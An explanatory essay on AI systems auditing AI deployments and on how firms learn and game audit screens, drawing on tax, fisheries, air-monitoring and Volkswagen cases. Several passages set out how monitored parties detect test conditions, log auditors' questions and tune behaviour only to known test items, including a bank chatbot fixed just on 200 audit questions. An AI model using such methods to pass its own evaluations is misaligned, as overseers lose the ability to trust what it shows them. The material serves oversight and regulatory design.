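# AI auditing of AI deployments, and how firms learn to pass it

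## What does it mean for AI to audit AI, and why would regulators want it?

AI auditing of AI means using one artificial intelligence system to check another that a firm has put to use. The checking system, or AI auditor, is usually a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) with tools that let it question other systems, open files and run tests. Regulators have reason to want AI auditors because firms are putting thousands of AI systems into use and few people can examine them properly. Tax authorities, bank supervisors and fraud investigators have used computer scores for decades to decide whom to investigate, and the people being checked have often worked out what information the scores depend on and changed it. The main question about AI auditors is whether they will be harder to fool.

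Suppose a national regulator has thirty examiners and is responsible for 10,000 AI deployments, each of which is one AI system that one firm uses for one purpose, such as a bank's loan-scoring model or a hospital's triage assistant. A proper examination takes one examiner about two weeks, so the thirty can examine roughly 690 deployments a year. At that pace, examining every deployment once would take fourteen and a half years, and the firms would have replaced most of the systems several times by then. An AI auditor could put a few hundred test questions to each system, read the logs of what the system did for real customers, compare the logs with the firm's description of the system, and flag the deployments where something looks wrong. The examiners could then spend their year on the flagged deployments.

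The numbers are invented, but the shortage is a real concern. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, and estimated that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. The paper calls this a first, rough approximation. The estimate covers only state-of-the-art general-purpose models, which a small number of companies make. Auditing the deployments that other firms build on those models would require additional staff.

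### Screening, auditing and monitoring

The AI auditor here is used for screening, which means it selects the firms that examiners will visit. It never determines that a firm has broken a rule. A screen is any automated test or score that determines which firms, filings or systems get closer examination and which pass without it. Every screen has a detection criterion, the feature, threshold or pattern that triggers a flag. A tax authority's criterion might be deductions above a certain share of income.

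An audit is the closer examination of one firm or system. People, software or both may carry it out, and it can establish a breach. It needs much better evidence than a screen does. An error in screening wastes a visit or misses a necessary one, but an error in an audit can lead to an undeserved fine or official approval of a harmful system.

Continuous monitoring is different again because it looks for changes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust their models and the surrounding software, and users change their habits. They propose that auditors examine slow-changing things such as governance at intervals, hold extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to continuously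 monitor fast-changing things such as a system's configuration. This monitoring can serve as a screen, with an alarm prompting an examiner to investigate, and can also show that an earlier audit no longer holds.

Researchers use the word "audit" loosely. Stein and colleagues, for instance, apply it to exploratory testing and monitoring as well as targeted audits. The claim that AI can audit AI might therefore mean that software can rank firms usefully, produce sound findings about one system, or detect when a system has changed. Good evidence that software can do one of these is only weak evidence that it can do the others.

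### How to score a screen

If 2% of the 10,000 deployments break some rule, 200 are in breach. The screen has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of real breaches, so it catches 180 of them and misses 20. It also produces false positives, which are flags on firms or systems that are not in breach. It wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 compliant deployments, or 490.

| | In breach | Not in breach | Total |
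|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flags the examiners receive, 180 turn out to be real breaches. This share, called the screen's precision, is 27%, so nearly three in four visits find nothing.

Even so, the screen is very useful to the regulator. Without it, thirty examiners who picked 690 deployments at random would expect to find about 14 breaches in a year. With it, they find 180 in slightly less time, assuming, generously, that an examiner who opens a file always finds the truth. This improvement is most of the case for AI auditors. However, 490 firms are examined despite having done nothing wrong, and 20 breaches pass the screen, indistinguishable from the 9,310 compliant deployments that also pass.

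Precision depends heavily on how common breaches are. If 10% of deployments were in breach, the same screen would produce 900 true flags and 450 false ones, for a precision of 67%. A vendor who quotes a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate has therefore not told the regulator what share of the flags will be worth following up. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The screen in the table classifies 94.9% of deployments correctly, while a screen that never flagged any would classify 98% correctly.

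### Who runs the software

The same AI auditor can be used by the firm that runs the AI system, by an outside auditor the firm hires, or by the regulator.

A firm that checks its own systems can examine them most closely, since it holds the logs and employs the staff who built or bought the software, but it also decides what to do about any problems it finds. An outside auditor is somewhat more independent, but Stein and colleagues note that auditors whom the audited firm selects have a reason to be lenient so that the firm will select them again. In their comparison, public bodies rank highest on independence but low on flexibility. Auditing software appeals to regulators because they cannot add staff quickly when the work grows.

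An audit can be split into the three stages used in the same comparison: devising the method, collecting the evidence, and judging it. Different parties can handle different stages. In US nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies and the operators' own staff both collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it. A regulator could likewise have an AI auditor collect the evidence and people judge it, which is a more modest step than "AI auditing AI" suggests.

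An auditor's access matters at least as much as who runs the auditing tool. Most outside assessments of AI today rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues, so the assessor sees roughly what a customer sees. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor could rule out any company deception that would affect the result. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and they judge the top two not yet feasible. They also suggest that where information is too sensitive to hand over, an AI system could analyse or summarise it and pass on only the result. The auditor would then rely on that system's honesty and competence as well as the firm's.

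### Gaming, compliance and error

The worked example assumes that firms don't react to the audit, but they may try to game it. Gaming means changing what the screen measures without changing the conduct or harm that the rule is about. For example, a bank's chatbot might give worse loan advice to customers with foreign names, and a regulator's AI auditor might test for this with a fixed set of 200 questions. If the bank retrains the chatbot until the bias is gone, it passes because it complies. If it corrects only the chatbot's answers to those 200 questions, it is gaming the test. The auditor can also get a false picture by accident, such as when a bug drops one conversation in ten from the logs that the bank hands over. Such accidents can make a firm look worse than it is just as easily as better, whereas gaming makes a pass more likely.

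Honest error and gaming can be impossible to tell apart in a single file, so an auditor who makes fair allowance for error also leaves room for gaming. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a figure to an auditor round after round. In the rounds it checks, the auditor flags the report only if it differs from the truth by more than chance would explain, and that margin is wider for smaller samples. Leaving aside any extra tolerance the regulator grants, the auditor flags a reported rate of 40% once it is off by about 3 percentage points if the sample is 1,000 cases, or 9.6 points if it is 100. A firm can therefore shrink its sample to overstate its figure by 5 points without being flagged. Other simulated firms report an old figure after things have got worse, calculate the figure in five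 defensible ways and submit the best, or tell the truth only in the rounds they know the auditor will check. The simulation shows that such tactics can work under given audit rules, but not how many real firms use them.

Some people are suspicious of the whole idea of gaming. The US Federal Reserve runs stress tests to estimate whether a bank's capital would survive a severe recession, and critics of publishing the models used in those tests feared that banks would game them. Randall Guynn, a lawyer who represents banks, replied in *A Case for Full Model, Scenario and Results Transparency* (2019) that "gaming" is a loaded word and that much of what it describes is "indistinguishable from compliance". For example, a driver who goes 74.9 where the speed limit is 75 could be described as either gaming the limit or obeying it.

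Drivers who stay just under a speed limit are obeying it, and Guynn is right that an authority that publishes a limit should expect people to stay just within it. The example works because speed is both what is measured and what is regulated. Most screens instead measure a proxy for what they regulate. A driver who brakes for a speed camera and then accelerates past it changes the reading but not the danger, and the Fed likewise worried that a bank might change its test result without changing its risks. Guynn finds this narrower concern more persuasive, but he would address it by forbidding specific manoeuvres and penalising banks that use them, which assumes that the supervisor can see them. His other example, cars that average 79.9 under the same limit of 75, is more awkward for him. Those drivers seem to have learned the speed at which police start writing tickets, and they are clearly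 breaking the limit even though the detection criterion lets them through.

The objection is still partly right. Calling a firm's behaviour gaming requires knowing what the rule is meant to achieve, and AI rules often require firms to keep documents and run processes. A firm that produces every document and changes nothing else may have done all that the law requires. In that case the problem is the rule, which a better screen would not fix.

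### The laws that create the demand

Four recent measures account for much of the checking that somebody will soon have to do.

The broadest requirement is Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of high-risk AI systems, including software for hiring and credit scoring, to collect and analyse evidence of how their systems behave throughout their lifetime. Because providers must do this themselves, the first effect is demand for self-monitoring tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, changed the timetable so that the Act's core requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans, with a template.

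It is less clear when Article 72 itself starts to apply. The postponement covers the chapter with the core requirements, but the monitoring article is in a different chapter. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, therefore treats monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates, 2027 and 2028, for incident reporting and the related duties. The difference may be small in practice, since lawmakers also postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk.

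The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. When an AI system is part of such a platform, the EU regulation of July 2026 makes the platform's risk assessment and yearly audit the first step in assessing that system. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate afterwards. For systems it supervises, the office can order firms to give it access and to preserve data, and it can appoint outside auditors.

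In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's framework requirements, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists further provisions on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The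 California and New York laws have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees this as a shift from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to show that the processes work.

The White House Accord is the least legally binding of the four and the most immediate. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it in late September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by the end of the month, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force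 sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December.

### Two senses of scalable oversight

These measures create different problems for regulators. The Illinois law and the Accord cover a small number of very large developers. A determined government could find enough people to audit all of them, but those people might not be able to judge what they were looking at. Article 72 will cover a great many ordinary systems. A competent examiner could judge most of them in two weeks each, but the regulator doesn't have enough examiner time to cover them all.

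"Scalable oversight" means oversight that remains effective as AI systems become more numerous or more capable. AI safety researchers are generally concerned with capability, and want to know how people can supervise a system whose work they can no longer check themselves. Regulators and compliance departments are more likely to be thinking of the number of systems. An AI auditor is a possible solution to both problems, so people can easily mistake success with one for progress on the other.

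To fill in the table of 10,000 deployments, somebody has to know that 200 of them are in breach. If the only difficulty is the number of systems, the regulator can estimate that figure by having examiners look closely at a random sample. If the systems are more capable than the examiners, even a close look may not show whether a deployment is in breach. In that case the regulator could not measure the screen's sensitivity or precision, and would have to trust the AI auditor on other grounds.

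## How do regulated parties learn what a screen looks for, and what does that do to it?

The screen in the example of 10,000 deployments flags 90% of breaches, but that figure describes firms that have not yet reacted to the screen. Once firms know what it looks for, some of those in breach will find it cheaper to avoid the flag than to obey the rule. Firms have several ways to find out what it looks for, most of them legal.

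### How the criterion gets out

Firms can often read what a screen looks for. Regulators publish many criteria because the law requires it, or because firms cannot follow a rule they have not seen. Italian small businesses, for example, could work out in advance how much revenue the tax authority expected them to report. Knowing when a screen will run can be as useful as knowing its criteria. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to post a calendar of the days on which part-time air monitors would run. It agreed to stop after its Office of Inspector General raised concerns, according to that office's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025).

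A firm also learns from its own audits. Each one shows where the examiners look, which documents they ask for and what they let pass. If the regulator flags six of a bank's forty AI systems, the bank can compare those six with the rest and guess what the regulator was looking for.

Advisers and software vendors pool these lessons. A consultant sees the audits of many clients, and a vendor that works out how to get its hiring software past a screen can send the fix to every customer in the next update. Consumers can find similar advice online. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a quick web search suggesting that more than 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score". People can also ask a chatbot how to improve their score, a situation that *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) models.

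Firms that hire former officials learn things that no document contains, such as which flags the office routinely ignores when it is busy. It is hard to say how much this matters, since the audit data don't record whom firms hire.

Firms can also experiment. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that keeping a classifier secret is a weak defence because outsiders can often learn about it from its results. Suppose a screen flags any firm whose complaint rate is above a secret threshold between 0% and 100%. A firm that files 50% and sees whether it is flagged halves the range of possible thresholds, and seven such filings locate the threshold to within one percentage point. Few firms could file seven reports a year with invented figures, but a vendor with many customers sees many real filings and their results. A regulator that gives firms its AI auditor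 for self-testing lets them run as many trials as they like.

The last channel matters most for AI auditors. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but cannot inspect the model, its training or its logs. The test questions go to the firm's own servers, where the firm can save them. After a few rounds, the firm may know which topics the auditor covers, how it phrases its questions and which accounts it uses.

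Air monitoring offers a rough precedent. In 2017 the Texas environmental agency gave a company near real-time readings from air monitors, at five-minute intervals. The EPA Office of Inspector General cites a media report alleging that the company used them to adjust its emissions and keep a nearby monitor's readings down. Oklahoma gave another of the company's facilities a similar feed, then withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

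### Comply, breach or disguise

Knowing the criterion does not by itself make a firm cheat. Suppose that complying with a rule costs the firm C. If it breaks the rule openly, it pays a fine F with probability p, or pF on average. If it disguises the breach, it pays G for the disguise and faces the same fine with a smaller probability q, for an average total of G + qF. A firm that cares only about average cost will choose the cheapest of the three.

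| Choice | Average cost | With F = 1,000 | With F = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | C | 100 | 100 |
| Breach openly | pF | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 0.2 × 3,000 = 600 |
| Breach and disguise | G + qF | 20 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 50 | 20 + 0.03 × 3,000 = 110 |

If disguise were impossible, the firm would comply, because complying costs 100 and breaching openly costs 200. But disguise costs only 50. Buying a better screen, the regulator's natural response, would raise p but wouldn't change the firm's choice in this example. Even if the regulator caught every open breach, the firm would still pay 50 to disguise its breach.

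Tripling the fine does work, since disguise then costs 110. The firm switches to compliance once the fine exceeds (C − G)/q, or about 2,667. But legislators usually cap fines, as Illinois did in its new law on the largest AI developers. A regulator that can't raise the fine can try to change the other terms. In this example, the firm would comply if q rose above 8%, if the disguise cost more than 70, or if compliance cost less than 50.

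Regulators may overlook that making compliance easier can discourage gaming. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more detailed model, where people can improve, manipulate or do nothing. If improving is easy, they choose it before manipulation becomes worthwhile, but if it is very hard, those who act at all manipulate.

If the screen were weak, with p at only 0.04, an open breach would cost the firm 40 and it wouldn't bother with a disguise. Raising p to 0.2 would then lead the firm to disguise the breach, and it would look to the regulator as if the breach had stopped.

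Raising p changes nothing only if q stays the same. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), a study of illegal fish sales in Chile, links the two. A seller who takes precautions escapes a fine in a share g of inspections, so q = p(1 − g). If p is 0.2 and q is 0.03, g is 0.85. If g stayed there, raising p above about 0.53 would push q past 0.08, and the firm would comply again. But in the paper's model, g rises with the number of past inspections, because sellers learn from each one. If tripling p to 0.6 also raised g to 0.95, q would still be 0.03 and the firm would carry on as before.

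The formula is incomplete, because managers may fear prison or bad publicity more than a fine, and many firms obey rules without calculating anything. It also treats p and q as known, but firms have to estimate them from the channels above. It is most useful for predicting what the least scrupulous firms will do, which are the firms a screen is meant to find.

### What the regulator sees afterwards

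The screen caught 180 breaches in its first year. Suppose the firms responsible for half of them learn to disguise their breaches, and everything else stays the same. The table compares this with what would happen if those firms complied instead. It also shows the result of a random audit, which estimates the true rate of breaches because it picks cases by chance rather than by score.

| | First year | Half of the 180 disguise | Half of the 180 comply |
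|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments in breach | 200 | 200 | 110 |
| Flags | 670 | 580 | about 585 |
| Real breaches among the flags | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 27% | 16% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 45% | 82% |
| Breaches expected in a random audit of 500 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |

A regulator that looks only at its flags can't tell the second column from the third. In both, there are fewer flags and the examiners find half as many breaches. A regulator that had just spent money on an AI auditor would be inclined to read this as better compliance. Sensitivity would distinguish the two columns, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many breaches the screen missed.

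The random audit can separate the two cases, because it would still find 10 breaches on average if firms were disguising them and only 5.5 if they had complied. But it is fairly imprecise at this size. If 200 breaches remained, a sample of 500 would turn up six or fewer about one time in eight by chance. The thirty examiners also lack the time for a sample that large. They can do about 690 examinations a year, so after following up 580 flags they can do only 110 random ones, which would find about two breaches.

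All this assumes that firms cannot fool the audit itself. If the disguise works on the examiners as well as on the screen, they will find an average of 5.5 breaches in a sample of 500, the same as if the firms had complied.

### Building a screen for people who know how it works

One response is to assume that everybody knows the criterion and design the screen accordingly. Computer scientists study this problem mathematically as strategic classification, in which those being classified change their features to get a better result. Hardt and colleagues introduce it with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a home is a good predictor of how well a child will do at school, so an admissions office might want to use it, but parents who hear about this can fill an attic with unread books.

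Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a classifier f that gives each case +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has features x, sees f, and can change x to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses y to maximize f(y) − c(x, y). Going from reject to accept raises f by 2, so a rejected Contestant will move whenever c(x, y) is less than 2 for some accepted y. Jury wants f(y) to match the true label of the original x as often as possible.

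Jury should therefore choose a bar that will sort people correctly after they have responded to it. Suppose that the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, that a book costs $10, and that a place is worth $400 to the parents. Parents will buy up to 40 books to get in. If the bar is at 100, every home that started with 60 or more will reach it. If the bar is at 140, only homes that started with 100 or more will reach it, and the school admits exactly the children it wanted. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves that, when scores are weighted sums of features, raising the pass mark by the most that anyone could profitably add cancels the effect of the gaming.

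Under this solution, a family with 100 books has to buy 40 more just to get in, and that expense is not counted in Jury's score, which measures only accuracy. In regulation, a compliant firm might similarly have to produce extra evidence because the regulator expects other firms to pad theirs.

It also requires the regulator to know what gaming costs, and it works best when the cost is about the same for everyone. If a large bank can doctor its records for a tenth of what a small lender would pay, a margin wide enough to stop the bank will keep out honest small lenders. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, near-optimal methods for what they call separable costs, where the cost of a change depends on separate values for the starting point and the end point, as with the books. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, which means no efficient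 method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Still, on data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimated costs were only roughly right.

The usual model also assumes that Contestant knows the classifier perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticises this assumption. Real people guess, and sometimes put effort into changing the wrong thing. The experiment by Björkegren and colleagues shows how much difference knowledge makes. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, much as digital lenders do. The app then offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to people whose phone use made them look, for example, like high earners. Only some participants received details of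 the decision rule.

Disclosing the rule reduced the accuracy of standard models by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for models that took into account how hard each behaviour was to fake. The researchers measured that difficulty by paying people to change particular habits. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to fake than incoming ones, which need somebody else's help. People also found it harder to manipulate how much their call lengths varied than the average length. The experiment involved individuals and small sums, so firms with compliance departments might well be better at faking. But it suggests that a regulator can publish its criteria with a modest loss of accuracy if it has chosen evidence that is hard to fake.

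### When to reveal what you will test

An auditor who can test only some of a firm's obligations has to decide whether to announce which ones. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, treats this as the same problem police face in deciding whether to say where the speed traps are. The right choice depends on how costly it is to comply and to monitor.

Suppose an AI system has to meet 100 requirements. Each costs 100 to meet, and the fine for each failed test is 1,000. If the auditor tests 15 requirements and keeps the list secret, the expected fine for neglecting any one requirement is 150, so the firm will meet all 100. If the auditor announces the list, the firm will meet only those 15.

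If the auditor can test only five requirements and keeps the list secret, the expected fine for neglecting any one requirement is 50, so the firm meets none of them. If the auditor announces the list, a fine is certain for neglecting any of those five, so the firm meets all five. In general, with k tests spread over n requirements, the firm meets more requirements under secrecy when the expected fine, (k/n)F, is greater than the cost of compliance, C, and more under announcement when it is smaller. In the second case, the expected fine is too small to make the firm meet any requirement, so it is better to make the fine certain for a few. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements of a test to students for whom learning takes a lot of effort.

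AI auditors make testing cheaper and so raise k, which favours secrecy as long as the list stays secret. But an auditor that sends its questions to the firm's own servers reveals part of the list each time. Announcing the list works less well when firms can disguise a breach. If disguising a failure costs 50 in total, as it did earlier, a firm that knows which five requirements the auditor will test will disguise its failures on all five rather than meet any of them. Bank supervisors have faced a similar choice over whether to publish their stress-test models.

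### Fish markets in Chile

A field experiment by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak shows how quickly regulated parties can learn. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a critically threatened fish, every September while it reproduces, but many market vendors sold it anyway. For September 2015, the researchers arranged with Sernapesca, the national fisheries service, to vary its inspections at random. The vendors travel in groups called circuits, which set up in different street markets on different days of the week. The experiment covered 106 circuits in Chile's five central regions, with 83 of them assigned to inspections. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

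In 39 of the inspected circuits, the inspectors came on a predictable schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine in the morning. In the other 44, the days changed from week to week. The researchers also varied the frequency, with one visit a week in 49 circuits and two in the other 34. Sernapesca ran an information campaign in some areas, both with and without inspections, that asked consumers not to buy hake in September.

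To measure illegal sales, the researchers had mystery shoppers make about 900 visits to stalls and ask for hake even if none was on display. Most of the shoppers were women between 40 and 50, because they looked like typical customers. The shoppers didn't know which markets were in which group, and the inspectors didn't know about the experiment. Mystery shopping is an outcome measure, meaning evidence of harm or conduct that comes from users, victims or third parties and not from the audited party. The researchers also surveyed consumers about their purchases, but considered the shoppers' reports the most reliable measure.

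The shoppers found that some vendors kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and said it dated from August, before the ban. The law made no exception for frozen hake, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who made this claim. Many of these vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake.

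Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points, compared with markets that had neither inspections nor the campaign. Once hidden and frozen fish are included, the reduction shrinks to 13 points and is no longer statistically significant. The table gives the effects on all hake sales and Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's estimates of the cost per fish saved.

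| | Change in share of stalls selling any hake (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| All inspections | −13.0 | $6.05 |
| Predictable schedule | −6.0 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19.2 | $4.51 |
| Two visits a week | −7.0 | $17.79 |
| One visit a week | −16.2 | $4.13 |
| Information campaign | −13.1 | $4.98 |

Only unpredictable visits had a statistically detectable effect, and their effect differed significantly from that of predictable visits (p = 0.036). When visits were predictable, the vendors seem to have worked out which market the inspectors would visit and sold their hake at the others. Direct evidence supports this shift, but it is weaker than the main result because Sernapesca chose which market in each circuit to inspect instead of picking one at random.

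More surprisingly, visiting twice a week worked less well than visiting once. The researchers think that vendors who saw more inspections learned to evade them faster. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth visit almost all were. The tricks also spread to uninspected markets close to inspected ones, where about 4% of vendors used them. The shoppers found no vendors doing so in markets more than ten kilometres away.

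An earlier version of *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019) connects this to a theory by the economist Okat, in which an auditor can do better by auditing less often, even when audits are free, because every audit teaches the other side something about the method. This would matter a great deal for AI auditors, which make extra rounds of testing almost free. But the evidence for it in Chile is thin, and the case for auditing less often is much weaker than the case for auditing unpredictably. The gap between one visit and two could easily be chance (p = 0.28), and the researchers had not specified their tests of learning in advance. In their simulations, frequent inspection does worse for a while and then does better again, and a month-long ban is too short to show whether that happens.

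The information campaign worked about as well as the inspections. Vendors in areas that had only the campaign neither hid nor froze their fish, because the campaign targeted customers and there were no inspectors to hide the fish from. The Chilean government expanded the campaign the following year.

### Pollution on days when nobody is measuring

The Chilean vendors had to discover the inspectors' schedule themselves, but American counties could look up the days on which their air would be monitored. Under the Clean Air Act, counties have to keep fine particles in the air below a national limit, and those that fail face costly controls on local industry. To save money, many monitoring sites ran only one day in six, on dates that the EPA published a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure the air around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013, including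 on days when the monitors were off.

The air was 1.6% dirtier on the unmonitored days. The gap is small, about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it is very hard to explain innocently, since weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when a site shut down for good, even though the official calendar continued. There was also no gap for other pollutants that were monitored on the same calendar but had no legal limit.

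The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was more than 7% in months after a county's readings had gone above the annual limit, and there was no gap when readings were far below it. Pollution also seems to have dropped on monitored days rather than risen on the others, which suggests that someone was briefly cutting back when a bad reading would have been expensive.

Zou doubts that factories could have coordinated this by themselves and found signs that local governments helped. Cities issue public warnings on days when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue one on a day when the monitors were running. Any single warning would have looked proper, and the pattern was visible only over thousands of days. Large gaps were also more likely in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below full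 capacity and can move production around.

The EPA Office of Inspector General repeated the analysis with newer data and got less clear results. From 2014 to 2020, pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days at sites that ran one day in three, where Zou had found almost no gap. The result was inconclusive at sites that ran one day in six, where he had found a gap. Pollution was also about 4% higher when daily monitors were off, which could mean that some local agencies scheduled maintenance for days when they expected dirty air. The two studies cover different years and use different pollution estimates, so they need not contradict each other, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

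Of 173 sites with worse air on unmonitored days, 31 met the current limit but would have failed it if the calculation had included that difference. The inspector general's office stressed that its results do not prove misconduct at any particular site. The EPA's air office replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses. It still promised to build a tool by January 2026 that would compare monitor readings with other measurements and flag suspicious sites.

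Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the movement of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The cars would also have passed a better laboratory test of the same kind. The fraud came to light after researchers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

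## What happens when taxpayers know how audits are chosen?

Tax authorities must decide how much to tell taxpayers about what triggers an audit. Most prefer secrecy, including the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not disclose the score it uses to choose many of its audits. From 1998, the Italian tax authority instead gave each small business a revenue figure and promised a lower risk of audit to those that reported at least that much. Firms gamed the figure on a huge scale, but the authority probably raised more tax by publishing it than it would have by hiding it.

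### A revenue target for every small firm

The Italian scheme, called the Sector Studies, covered businesses and self-employed people with revenue of up to €5.2 million. For each line of business, analysts at a publicly owned company estimated how revenue depended on operating costs, staff, equipment, premises and location. A restaurant owner, for example, typed these details into a free program called Gerico, which calculated the revenue the tax authority presumed she had. If she reported less, the authority had grounds for an audit. If she reported at least that much, the law exempted her from audits under the scheme, but the authority could still audit her for other reasons.

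The authority released Gerico each year after the tax year had ended, so when owners learned their thresholds, their sales were already fixed but they could still change what they reported. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) analysed almost 26.7 million filings from 2007 to 2016 and found that reported values bunched heavily just on the safe side of a threshold. From 2007 to 2010, the number of filings at the threshold or within one percentage point above it was about 9.6 times what a smooth curve would predict.

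Real sales are unlikely to have landed so precisely on a number that nobody had yet seen. Bunching also didn't grow in the years after each update of the formulas, as it would have if firms had slowly learned to run their businesses to hit the target. It was heavier in places with more tax evasion, by twelve different measures, one of which came from 620,000 anonymous tips posted on a website. It was also heavier in trades that sell to the public, who don't report their purchases to the tax authority.

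Another weakness of the threshold was that the analysts estimated it from firms' past declarations. If most restaurants had always underreported their revenue, the presumed revenue for a restaurant would be too low, and a firm could meet its target exactly while still hiding as much as its competitors.

### How gaming can raise revenue

To explain why publication might still be worthwhile, Di Gregorio and colleagues model a firm deciding how much income to hide. Let τ be the tax rate, p the chance of an audit, and γ the penalty as a multiple of the evaded tax. Each hidden euro saves the firm τ(1 − pγ) on average. Hiding income also takes effort, and more effort as the amount grows, so the firm stops when hiding one more euro would cost as much as it saves.

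Suppose the tax rate is 40% and a firm that is caught pays twice the tax it evaded. If the chance of an audit is 10%, each hidden euro saves 32 cents on average. If the cost of hiding another euro also rises by one cent for every €1,000 already hidden, the firm will hide €32,000. It would hide €28,000 if the audit chance were 15%, and €36,000 if it were 5%.

Now the authority publishes a threshold of €100,000. It audits 15% of the firms that report less than this and 5% of the rest. The table compares this rule with a secret one under which every firm expects a 10% chance of an audit.

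| True income | Reported under the secret rule | Reported under the published rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| €90,000 | €58,000 | €62,000 | +€4,000 |
| €115,000 | €83,000 | €100,000 | +€17,000 |
| €135,000 | €103,000 | €100,000 | −€3,000 |
| €160,000 | €128,000 | €124,000 | −€4,000 |
| Total: €500,000 | €372,000 | €386,000 | +€14,000 |

The difference comes from the firm with €115,000, which would rather hide €15,000 at a 5% risk than €28,000 at a 15% risk, so it raises its report to the threshold. All four firms still evade tax, and the two richest evade more than before. But the authority receives higher reports in total and needs fewer audits. With a hundred firms of each kind, it would carry out 30 audits instead of 40.

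The outcome depends on how many firms of each kind there are. If most had true incomes well above the threshold, publishing it would lose money. In the model, the case for publication is also stronger when the authority can carry out few audits in a group of firms, because those firms then evade heavily and could report much more. Lazear's argument for announcing which rules will be tested likewise applies when enforcement is limited.

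### What the Italian estimates measure

Economists, including Santoro and Fiorio in 2011, had already studied the Sector Studies, but Di Gregorio and colleagues were the first to ask whether publishing the thresholds increased the income firms declared. Their two main estimates are easy to confuse because they come from two papers with the same title.

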